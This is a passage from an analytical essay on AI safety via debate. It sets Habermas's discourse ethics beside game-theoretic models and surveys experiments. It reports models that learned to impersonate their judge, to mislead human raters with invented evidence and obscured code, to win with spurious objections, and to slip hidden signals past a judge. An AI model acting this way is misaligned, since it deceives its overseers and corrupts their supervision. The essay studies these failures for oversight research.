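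Habermas also thought that a discussion can be restricted without becoming irrational. *Law and Morality* (Habermas, 1986) lists four ways in which legal procedure limits argument: it ties the argument to existing law, selects the topics and assigns the burden of proof, regulates who takes part and in which role, and sets time limits. He held that argument keeps its own logic within these limits. AI debate has rough counterparts, since the debaters work from a fixed file on a single question, in assigned roles and with a limited number of turns. Habermas proposed examining real courts by asking how far their procedures make room for argument and how far they distort it, and one can ask the same about a debate protocol.

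The same lecture points out that an outsider can check whether a court has followed its rules, but only participants can judge whether people have really taken up the moral point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says something similar about formal debates. In the bridge debate, software can confirm that both debaters kept to the word limit and quoted the file accurately, but not that either of them raised the most important objection.

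### What an audience does to self-interested speakers

In a 1998 discussion of morality, Habermas wrote that the practice of argument makes participants look beyond their own point of view. The political theorist Jon Elster explained a similar effect by self-interest. He observed that delegates to constitutional assemblies who want a measure for selfish reasons seldom say so in public. They say that it is fair, or good for the country, because the real reason would not persuade listeners with different interests. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

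The hypocrisy can have real effects. Suppose a landowner opposes a tax on land by arguing that the state should treat all forms of wealth alike. If someone later proposes to abolish a tax exemption for farms, the landowner has to go along with it or look like a fraud. But the effect is limited, because self-interested speakers can usually find an impartial principle that supports something close to what they want. Having listeners changes the reasons the landowner gives, but it may only slightly change what he tries to get.

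The effect is probably weaker in AI debate. A debater that asked for the judge's vote because it wanted the reward would lose, so training favours talking about the engineer. But in a dispute over facts, even a misleading reason sounds impartial. "I have looked at the photos of the crack" reveals no one's interests, so the debater has nothing to be embarrassed about.

Unlike a debater, the landowner also has to live with his principle. A debater may argue in one debate that a single line from an email settles the matter, and in the next that a single line without its context proves nothing, because the second judge will never hear of the first debate. Within one debate, though, the opponent can quote a contradiction back, so the debater faces much the same pressure to be consistent as the landowner.

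### The four presuppositions in the bridge debate

Habermas came to regard four presuppositions about the process of argument as the most important. People who argue have to assume that the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, that everyone has an equal voice, that they are free to speak honestly without deception or self-deception, and that nothing in the procedure coerces them. Nobody could prove that a real discussion met all four, but people may treat its result as reasonable only if they have looked for obvious violations and found none. Nobody seems to have checked an AI debate against this list, though the bridge inquiry has rules simple enough to make such a check possible.

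The protocol is best at securing equal voice. Both debaters have the same abilities, the same file and the same number of turns, whereas in a real lawsuit one side can often afford a better lawyer. But one answer may still be harder to defend than the other. Suppose each debater has 600 words, and the engineer's innocence depends on comparing three drawings to work out which structure the photos show. The debater for "she knew" needs only one sentence from an email. Its opponent may need all 600 words, and a judge with no engineering training may still not follow the comparison.

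In the simplest version of debate, the judge only gives a verdict. She can't ask what "the crack" refers to, so she has to hope that one of the debaters will choose to explain it.

The protocol does worse on exclusion. It usefully guarantees that each answer has an advocate, since a judge who heard only one side might never learn that there was another. But neither the engineer nor the inspector who took the photos takes part. The debaters are copies of one model, so if one misreads a technical abbreviation, the other may too, and nobody else is there to notice. The choice of answers can also exclude what the inquiry most needs to hear. For example, the engineer may have received a report of the crack and never opened it, which neither "she knew" nor "she did not know" conveys.

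Freedom from deception is the presupposition that the protocol most clearly breaks. One debater has to defend the false answer, and the designers count on the opponent to expose any deception and on the judge to recognise when it has been exposed. In effect, they have moved the duty of honesty from the debaters to the judge, who is the only participant who has to form an honest opinion and report it.

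This is a lot to ask of the judge, since the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still often wrong after hearing a debate. She also can't rely on which debater seems more sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas holds that argument can't settle whether someone is sincere, and that one has to compare what he says with how he behaves. The entry's example is a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but always ignores them. In the bridge debate, the closest equivalent would be to swap the sides and run the debate again. The same model would presumably produce equally strong statements of conviction for the opposite answer. A sensible judge would therefore ignore every expression of conviction and look only at the quotations and the inferences drawn from them.

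Coercion is harder to assess. The debaters can't threaten each other, and they can reach the judge only through text that she is free to disbelieve, so in the ordinary sense the exchange is less coercive than many meetings. But Habermas describes people in argument as relieved of the pressures of action and able to treat a disputed claim as a hypothesis and see where it leads. A debater gets −1 if it follows the evidence to the other side's answer. Similarly, most people would say that a witness was not free to speak if her employer fined her for every fact that hurt the company, even though nothing physically stopped her.

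It is doubtful whether anyone can coerce a language model, for the same reason it is doubtful whether a model has intentions. But whether or not the debaters are coerced, the judge hears relevant facts only when they help one of them win. Here too the designers rely on someone who isn't under the same pressure. The human judge in the bridge inquiry gains nothing by voting for either side, so she can change her mind between the second and third turns without losing anything. In this respect she fits Habermas's description of a participant in discourse better than either debater does.

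### Where the comparison with courts fails

If Habermas was right about courts, most of these violations need not prevent a search for truth. Lawyers routinely break some of the same presuppositions, but courts have other arrangements to make up for this, and AI debate lacks several of them.

One is the law of perjury, under which a witness whose lie worked can still go to prison if someone finds out years later. In a training debate, a lie that works earns +1 and nobody returns to it. The software that checks quotations in the bridge debate is a partial substitute, but it checks only the wording. A debater can still quote the line about the photos correctly and falsely say that they show the bridge.

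Lawyers also have duties to the court. In the United States, for example, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact to a judge, and a prosecutor must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. A defence lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer a damaging document, so selective quotation is common in court as well. But a lawyer who breaks these rules can lose her licence, which is worth more to her than any one case, whereas a debater trained only to win has nothing at stake apart from the verdict. One could instruct the debater to be candid, but wherever candour loses votes, training rewards it for being less candid.

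Courts also have a rule for when the evidence is inconclusive. If a prosecutor can't prove that the engineer knew, the court acquits her, and people understand that the acquittal may mean only that there was doubt. The debate judge, however, has to name a winner even if she finds the two sides almost equally convincing. If she then votes that the engineer knew, the record looks the same as if the file had contained a signed confession.

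The losing party in a lawsuit can often appeal. This depends on the judge's obligation to give reasons, since a higher court needs something to examine. In AI debate the judge may give only a verdict, which becomes a reward, and a mistaken verdict then strengthens whatever habit produced it. Some form of appeal would be possible, though. Take the earlier example, in which a misleading quotation wins 70% of the time and a fair summary has an expected reward of +0.2. Suppose that reviewers with more time re-examine a share *q* of the debates, always spot the misleading quotation, reverse any win it produced, and leave the fair summary's results alone. The misleading quotation then wins only 0.7(1 − *q*) of the time, and its expected reward is

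2 × 0.7(1 − *q*) − 1 = 0.4 − 1.4*q*.

This falls below +0.2 once *q* exceeds one in seven. If the reviewers noticed the trick only half the time, they would have to re-examine more than two in seven debates. Reviewers who never noticed it would make no difference however many debates they read, so an appeal helps only if more time or better training lets reviewers see what the first judge missed.

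The remaining difference is in the judge's powers. Habermas could rely heavily on an impartial judge partly because the judges he knew best could investigate for themselves. A German criminal court has to investigate the facts on its own initiative, and the presiding judge questions witnesses and can call for evidence that neither side has offered. If such a judge read "I have looked at the photos of the crack", they would send for the photos. The judge in the bridge debate sees the photos only if one of the debaters expects to gain by showing them.

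## Can a debate find the truth when neither debater seeks it?

A debate can find the truth even if neither debater seeks it, provided that it is easier to win by arguing for the true answer. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the rule gives them roughly equal halves, although each wants the bigger one. Supporters of AI debate claim that its rules can similarly lead to the truth when each debater only wants to win.

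The cake rule, in which one child cuts and the other chooses first, works because the second child can see which piece is bigger. Debate relies on a judge who may not be able to tell which argument is better, so its success depends on how often she rejects a lie.

### When lying pays

So far a coin toss has assigned the sides in the bridge debate. Now let each copy of the model choose its own answer, as in the original proposal, and suppose that the engineer in fact did not know about the crack. If both debaters give the same answer, neither has an advantage and each expects a reward of 0. If one lies and says that she knew, while the other answers honestly, the judge decides against the lie with probability *r*, the refutation rate. The liar gets −1 with probability *r* and +1 otherwise, so it expects

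(1 − *r*) − *r* = 1 − 2*r*.

| A debater's answer | Expected reward if the opponent is honest | Expected reward if the opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 2*r* − 1 |
| A lie | 1 − 2*r* | 0 |

When *r* = 0.8, a liar's expected score against an honest opponent is −0.6, and an honest debater's against a liar is +0.6. The expected score is therefore 0.6 higher for honesty, whatever the opponent does. When *r* = 0.4, the liar's expected score is +0.2 and the honest debater's is −0.2, so the expected score is 0.2 higher for lying, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is the better choice only if *r* is above one half. Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which in this simple game means that *r* is above one half. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

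Letting the debaters choose their answers magnifies any advantage that the true or false answer has. If the sides were assigned, a judge with *r* = 0.8 would be right 80% of the time. If the debaters choose, both learn to be honest, and she is always right, even though she would still believe one lie in five. With *r* = 0.4, both learn to give the false answer, that the engineer knew. Nobody contradicts them, and a judge who would have been right in 40% of contested debates is always wrong.

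The average value of *r* can also look safe when lying is still the best strategy on some questions. If *r* is 0.85 for ninety questions and 0.35 for another ten, the average is 0.8, but a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart does best by lying about the ten.

What makes *r* high or low? The opponent has to find the flaw in the lie, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. When either step fails, the verdict depends on how plausible the lie looked in the first place. If *s* is the chance that the opponent produces a refutation the judge understands, and *b* is the chance that she rejects the lie even without one, then

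*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In the misleading email example, the refutation is the next line. If the opponent finds it 80% of the time and the judge then sees the point 75% of the time, *s* is 0.6. If she otherwise guesses, *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8. In the second version, the refutation requires comparing three drawings. If the opponent works it out 40% of the time and the judge then follows it half the time, *s* is 0.2. If the email is so damning that she would reject the lie only 25% of the time without the comparison, *b* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.4.

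These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, *r* is at least one half if the judge just guesses when the refutation fails. This is true however weak the opponent is. Lying is the better strategy only when the lie at first looks more convincing than the truth and the refutation fails too often to make up for it.

Human judges may be easy to mislead in this way. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite experiments in which people trusted messages too much even though they knew what the sender stood to gain. In other experiments they cite, listeners trusted messages too little. Excessive distrust would not necessarily help, because the judge has to believe the refutation.

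### Talk that nobody can check

A debater can't always refute a false claim. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. Economists have studied this situation as "cheap talk", which means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a listener whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reveals the truth only roughly, and reveals more of it when the two want more similar things.

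Suppose a contractor has measured the damage to a bridge on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the damage warrants, while the contractor wants the owner to spend 0.1 more. If the owner believed exact figures, the contractor would overstate the damage by 0.1, so the owner can't believe them. But the contractor can credibly say whether the damage is above or below 0.3. The owner then spends the midpoint of the reported range, 0.65 for "above" or 0.15 for "below". A contractor who has measured exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so those with worse damage prefer to say "above" and those with less prefer to say "below". If the contractor wanted an extra 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

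A debater is a more extreme case than this contractor, because it is rewarded for the same verdict whatever the facts are. If a statement made the judge more likely to vote its way, the debater would make that statement whether or not it was true, so the judge would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists this as a case where communication always fails, along with the case where speaker and listener have exactly opposed interests.

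Adding an opponent doesn't help the judge if neither debater can prove anything. The debaters can use the same words and want the same verdicts whether or not the engineer knew, so the game is the same in both cases. If both played perfectly, the judge would vote "she knew" equally often in each case, say 70% of the time. The judge would then be right in 70% of the cases where the engineer knew and 30% of those where she didn't. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the judge would be right half the time overall, which is no better than chance.

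Wolitzky describes one way a listener can get the truth from two speakers by words alone, which is to punish both whenever their reports differ. A parent might cancel an outing unless two children tell the same story. Zero-sum reward rules this out, because anything bad for one debater is good for the other.

### Checkable evidence and rival parties

A debate is more likely to find the truth when the judge can verify some of what she hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into those about cheap talk and those in which people can withhold information but not lie. The bridge debate mixes the two, since the judge can trust that the quotations are genuine, but the debaters' comments on them are cheap talk.

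Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that rival parties with verifiable information will together reveal everything relevant. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need the rivalry. If only the debater for "she knew" speaks, and it quotes "I have looked at the photos of the crack" and stops, a judge can infer that the rest of the email doesn't help its case, provided she knows that the email continues and that the debater could freely have quoted more. But a judge with one afternoon to read several thousand pages usually doesn't know that a line is missing, so she has no reason to be suspicious.

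Milgrom and Roberts found that rivalry is not generally enough to bring out the truth when the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less informed. Two firms that compete for a contract may both prefer to say nothing about a fault their products share. Rivalry does more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a zero-sum debate, a document that hurts one side's chances helps the other's, so one side always wants the judge to see it and the two have nothing to gain by hiding it together. This may be the best argument for zero-sum reward, though Habermas would object that such a reward leaves the debaters with nothing to agree on.

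However, a debater who wants to show a document may not have time to. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein modelled this problem in *Debates and Decisions* (2001). In their model, each of five facts favours one side or the other, which makes 32 possible patterns, and the right answer is the side that most of the facts favour. The debaters know all five facts and can show only those that really favour them, but the judge has time for just two. If one debater shows two facts and the other stays silent, even the best rule for reaching a verdict gives the wrong answer in four patterns. If one debater shows a fact and the other then responds with one, the best rule is wrong in only three.

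Such a rule can look arbitrary. One that achieves three errors lists which replies count against each opening fact, and the first debater wins unless its opponent can show one of them:

| Opening fact | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 3 |

Under the judge's rule, fact 2 is a good reply to fact 1, but not the other way round. A reply's worth depends on what it answers, because the judge draws a conclusion from the opponent's failure to produce a particular fact. This works without either debater wanting the right verdict, but the judge has to stick to the rule even when a reply that doesn't count seems sensible to her.

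Someone also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why it can be cheaper to employ two partisans than one impartial investigator when pay can depend only on the decision. In a simple version, a search for evidence on either side succeeds 30% of the time, and evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the case undecided. The investigator is paid if the case is decided either way. Searching one side gives a 30% chance of pay, and searching both gives 42%, because the second search may undo the first. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the fee is more than eight times the cost of a search. An advocate paid only for a decision in favour of one side gains 21 points by searching, so a fee of five times the cost is enough.

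If searches succeeded half the time or more, no fee would persuade the investigator to look at both sides. A single model reading the bridge file for a reward tied to the verdict would have a similar reason to stop once it had enough for one answer, while an opposing debater would have a reason to keep reading.

### How a weak judge could check a long argument

In these economic models, the judge can understand the evidence she is shown. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to work even when the full case for an answer is too long for any person to read, and they used computational complexity theory to argue that it could.

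"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can settle the questions in the class called P on its own. If one model supplies a solution for it to check, it can settle those in NP, such as whether an exam timetable without clashes exists. With two models that play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. An answer is right if its defender has a winning strategy, as in a board game, with an opening statement and then a response to whatever the opponent says, until the judge agrees.

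Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 170. If she correctly puts 95 below 500, she has to claim 75 above it, where there are only 73. Bob, her opponent, points to the upper half, Alice has to split that in turn, and after about ten rounds she is claiming that some particular number is prime, perhaps 901. The judge finds that 901 is 17 times 53, and Alice loses. The judge only had to do some addition and check one number. Alice's best strategy would have been to say 168 at the start, whether or not she cares about the truth.

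In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer to the step and three further bits, which are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. They proved that for any question an efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. The judge in their model trusts neither debater and relies entirely on the opposition between the two.

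These are strong results about an idealised game. Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes "analogies only", since they don't expect real models to solve all such problems. A person reading an argument is also less dependable than an algorithm testing whether 901 is prime. The proofs' most damaging assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false step.

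### Lies that nobody can locate

In practice, Bob may know that Alice is lying but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that it arose in experiments without anyone designing it.

One example is a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. Alice says that the number itself is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob can only guess which, and when he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again. After twenty rounds, the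 chance that he has guessed right every time is one in 10²⁰, so he has practically no chance of refuting Alice, although both debaters know she is wrong.

In this case, Bob could explain the quick test to the judge instead. But if the false conclusion were about something like a million lines of software, he might have only a justified suspicion to offer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose prover-estimator debate, in which Alice (the prover) still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob (the estimator) only has to say how probable each of them is. Alice then has to choose one and say whether his figure is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to how far off it is, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Bob's figure is compared with his own figures for the next set of smaller claims or, in the last round, with a human judgement. So Bob can answer the ten claims about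 factors by giving each a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. That ignorance used to protect her lie, but now it means she gains little from it, because she will most likely pick a range without a factor, where Bob is off by 0.1. If she repeats the trick, he'll be off by about 0.01.

The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and can divide the argument in a *stable* way, meaning that small errors in the parts have only small effects on the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. If 50 out of 99 support it, a single mistake can overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. When Alice has no stable argument,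 the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false claim.

For Bob, the theorem guarantees only that every dishonest strategy of Alice's can be defeated by some Bob, on average over many questions. He has to adapt to her strategy, so the proof treats her as moving first and him as responding (the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium). The proof also lets the computation he needs grow with 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of parts in each division. Ten parts already give a factor of about a billion, so *q* has to stay small. With ρ = 4 and a debate of depth five, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of only 1/4,096, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. If the assumptions hold on nearly all questions, however, Alice's answers are nearly always correct at equilibrium. The first version of the theorem had an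 error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this for the same class of problems. Bob may now either dispute a part of Alice's argument or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers support some statistical assumption, when at most half do. She must then have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, which is a quarter of those she counts on her side. If Bob picks one of hers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim.

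If she has to defend that claim in the same way, and then another beneath it, his chance of reaching a falsehood is at least 1/64. At that rate, lying would be a very good strategy for Alice in a single debate. But if one exposed falsehood is enough to defeat her, repeating the debate 45 times raises the chance that she loses above one half, and with 300 repetitions she would escape less than once in a hundred. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would take almost a million judgements.

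Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Alice's ten claims about factors would fail immediately, since one error among them overturns the conclusion. But if Alice truthfully said that a number was prime and argued for it in the same way, she would fail too, so she would need a sturdier argument.

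### Whether training finds the honest strategy

These theorems all describe what the best players would do. A model does not start training as one of them, and it learns about the judge only from her verdicts.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give an example in which a debater can get stuck on the wrong answer. A proposer gives one of two possible answers and one of two possible arguments. One argument settles the matter whatever the responder says, while the other leaves the verdict to the responder. Suppose that the responder always echoes the proposer. One time in four, the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the argument that settles nothing. It then wins every round, so it never tries anything else and is wrong forever. This responder counts as optimal only because Lechner and colleagues first judge responders by their worst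 possible losses, which are the same for every responder. A responder trained on its actual wins would presumably learn to contradict the proposer. When they count only the losses that the responder could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

They constructed another example in which even this better measure is not enough. Opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The cooperative responder raises objections to help the judge reach the right conclusion, which is close to what Habermas meant by a cooperative competition for the better argument.

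That result does not clearly favour Habermas over the designers of debate, because the cooperating debaters in the proof share the goal of giving true answers, and instilling that goal is the problem debate was meant to solve. If training rewarded two models jointly for winning the judge's approval, they would have a common interest in misleading her. Lechner and colleagues also found that cooperation is fragile when the judge errs. In some of their examples, *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*, where *d* is the most mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, the share of mistakes eventually falls to the share of corrupted rounds.

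### Reliable results and accepted reasons

Even if the practical difficulties were solved and the debate about the engineer nearly always ended with the true answer, a follower of Habermas could object that no one need have accepted that answer for reasons.

Habermas accepted coordination of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that large modern societies can't settle everything by reaching agreement, so they leave some matters to what he called systems, chiefly markets and bureaucracies. In a market, money coordinates much of what people would otherwise have to discuss. If a poor harvest makes wheat scarce, the price rises, bakers use less of it and farmers sow more. They respond sensibly to the shortage without discussing it, and most of them may not know the cause. But Habermas objected when money or power displaced discussion where people need to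 understand one another, as when market strategies come to govern a university.

A debate between two trained models resembles a market in that each participant pursues its own reward and the designers hope for a useful result that neither intends. But a verdict such as "she knew" is an assertion about a person, who can dispute it, whereas a price is neither true nor false, and a baker who pays it asserts nothing.

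How far the judge has reasons of her own depends on the debate. If she reads the line about the access road, she has much the same reason to acquit the engineer as if a colleague had shown it to her in good faith. In the debate about primes, she learns only that 901 is not prime. If Alice had told the truth, the judge would accept the figure of 168 because Bob failed to show an error. She would then be trusting the procedure, much as people trust a blood test, and her reason would be only as good as the evidence that Bob would have found an error if there had been one.

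Even when the verdict is correct, the debate may have changed what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are clearly wrong. Small deviations don't lose the debate, so a debater can shift many of its reports slightly to convey something nobody asked about. The amount it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for deviations that persist from round to round, which limits this but gives the judge more work. In the bridge inquiry, a debater could win by arguing honestly that the engineer did not know, and choose, from the many emails that prove it, the ones that make the inspector look careless. The judge would then reach a true verdict about the engineer but also form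 a low opinion of the inspector, which nobody had argued for or had a chance to answer.

The Habermasian reply is compatible with the designers' main claim, since on Habermas's later view of truth a verdict can be true however the judge reached it. But the reply refutes the further idea that a debate which reliably ends in the truth thereby produces an understanding between the people concerned. The engineer might believe the inquiry when it tells her that its procedure is right nineteen times out of twenty, but she could still ask which document is supposed to show that she knew.

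## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to win?

Accuracy has usually risen a little when researchers trained models to win against an opponent. When they trained models to persuade a judge unopposed, the models became more convincing but hardly more correct. Models asked to reach agreement with each other beat a single model on some tasks and lost accuracy on others. Some of these experiments count how often the judge picks the right answer and others count how often the model gives one, but neither figure measures whether the model argued honestly.

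### A solver and a critic

The best evidence that training to win can help comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The trained model played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25, so each could still gain only at the other's expense.

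The team compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training her on the correct answers. The last method serves only as a rough upper bound, since anyone who had the answers would not need a judge. The table shows Alice's best accuracy on problems not used in training.

| What Alice was rewarded for | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
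| Convincing the judge despite a critic | 74.7% |
| Giving the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). The judge alone could solve only 66.7% of the problems, so in every case it was supervising a model that had become better at solving them.

Two percentage points is a small difference, but the more important one came later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so training didn't have to stop at the right moment. That is an advantage on tasks without known answers, where nobody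 can tell when accuracy has peaked.

Some of that advantage may be due to slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value in the debates to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The comparison is also based on just three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the correct answers.

The debates also needed a word limit, which the original proposal did not include. In early trials Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy held up only after the team limited him to between 50 and 150 words. The team thinks that a debater will normally come to exploit the judge's errors unless something restrains it, and cites a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic won with spurious objections. However, 150 words may be too few to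 explain a subtle mistake.

Bob's behaviour confirms the suspicion that zero-sum reward trains debaters out of conceding. Early in training he often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. In some runs his instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and in others they were to give the strongest evidence against Alice. After training he behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

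Training with this reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and sometimes admitted that she was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training, she solved the problems about as well as if nobody had told her to fail. The same kind of reward had made Alice more truthful and Bob less so, presumably because correct solutions were the easiest way for Alice to win, while Bob could win only by objecting.

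### Debates about a hidden text

Most earlier experiments resemble the bridge debate, with a short story in place of the engineer's file. They use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the story but the judge cannot, and software marks which of the debaters' quotations are genuine.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected persuasive arguments instead of training their debaters to win. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story being debated, rated how persuasive each version was, and the debater used the highest-rated one. Both language models and people judged the debates.

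| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. With consultants, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped those with the wrong answer more, and accuracy fell.

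Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. This is surprising, because a judge who doesn't know what "the crack" refers to would seem to gain a lot from asking. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. However, the human results come from only 47 questions.

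In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned for the task. Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the researchers had not rewarded the debaters for it. They also trained a consultant in the same way. The judge then sided with the consultant about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

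The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that figure is uncertain, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters that had persuaded the first judge generally also persuaded a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

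*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using models that had not been trained to debate. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, both did worse after reading a debate.

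Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. If researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be right half the time. Kenton and colleagues also counted only the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given itself. On questions with no hidden text or images, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 84%. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did better with such a consultant than with a debate. An opponent made judges much better at noticing when the first model was wrong, but also made them doubt it more often when it was right. So which protocol is better depends on how often the model is wrong, which supervisors usually don't know.

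### Persuading without an opponent

Much ordinary training resembles consultancy, since it rewards a single model for answers that a rater approves of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, a model learns to produce what people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they earned twice as much if they got it right.

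After the model was trained with one reward model, human raters approved of its answers 6 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They believed the model's wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers.

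The result was much the same with computer programs. The model was rewarded for writing programs that passed their two simplest tests, which imitated how the raters usually checked a program. The raters had ten minutes and could run the code, but their approval still rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but after training it wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people look for.

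Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models without human judgments, using a model's own verdicts on their answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the judging model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Zhou calls this self-play, but the setup gave no model an incentive to point out mistakes.

Competition alone does not supply that reason. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, twenty simulated customers compared two versions of a pitch, and the model learned from the version most of them preferred. Harmful content such as false product claims, invented news or populist rhetoric became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

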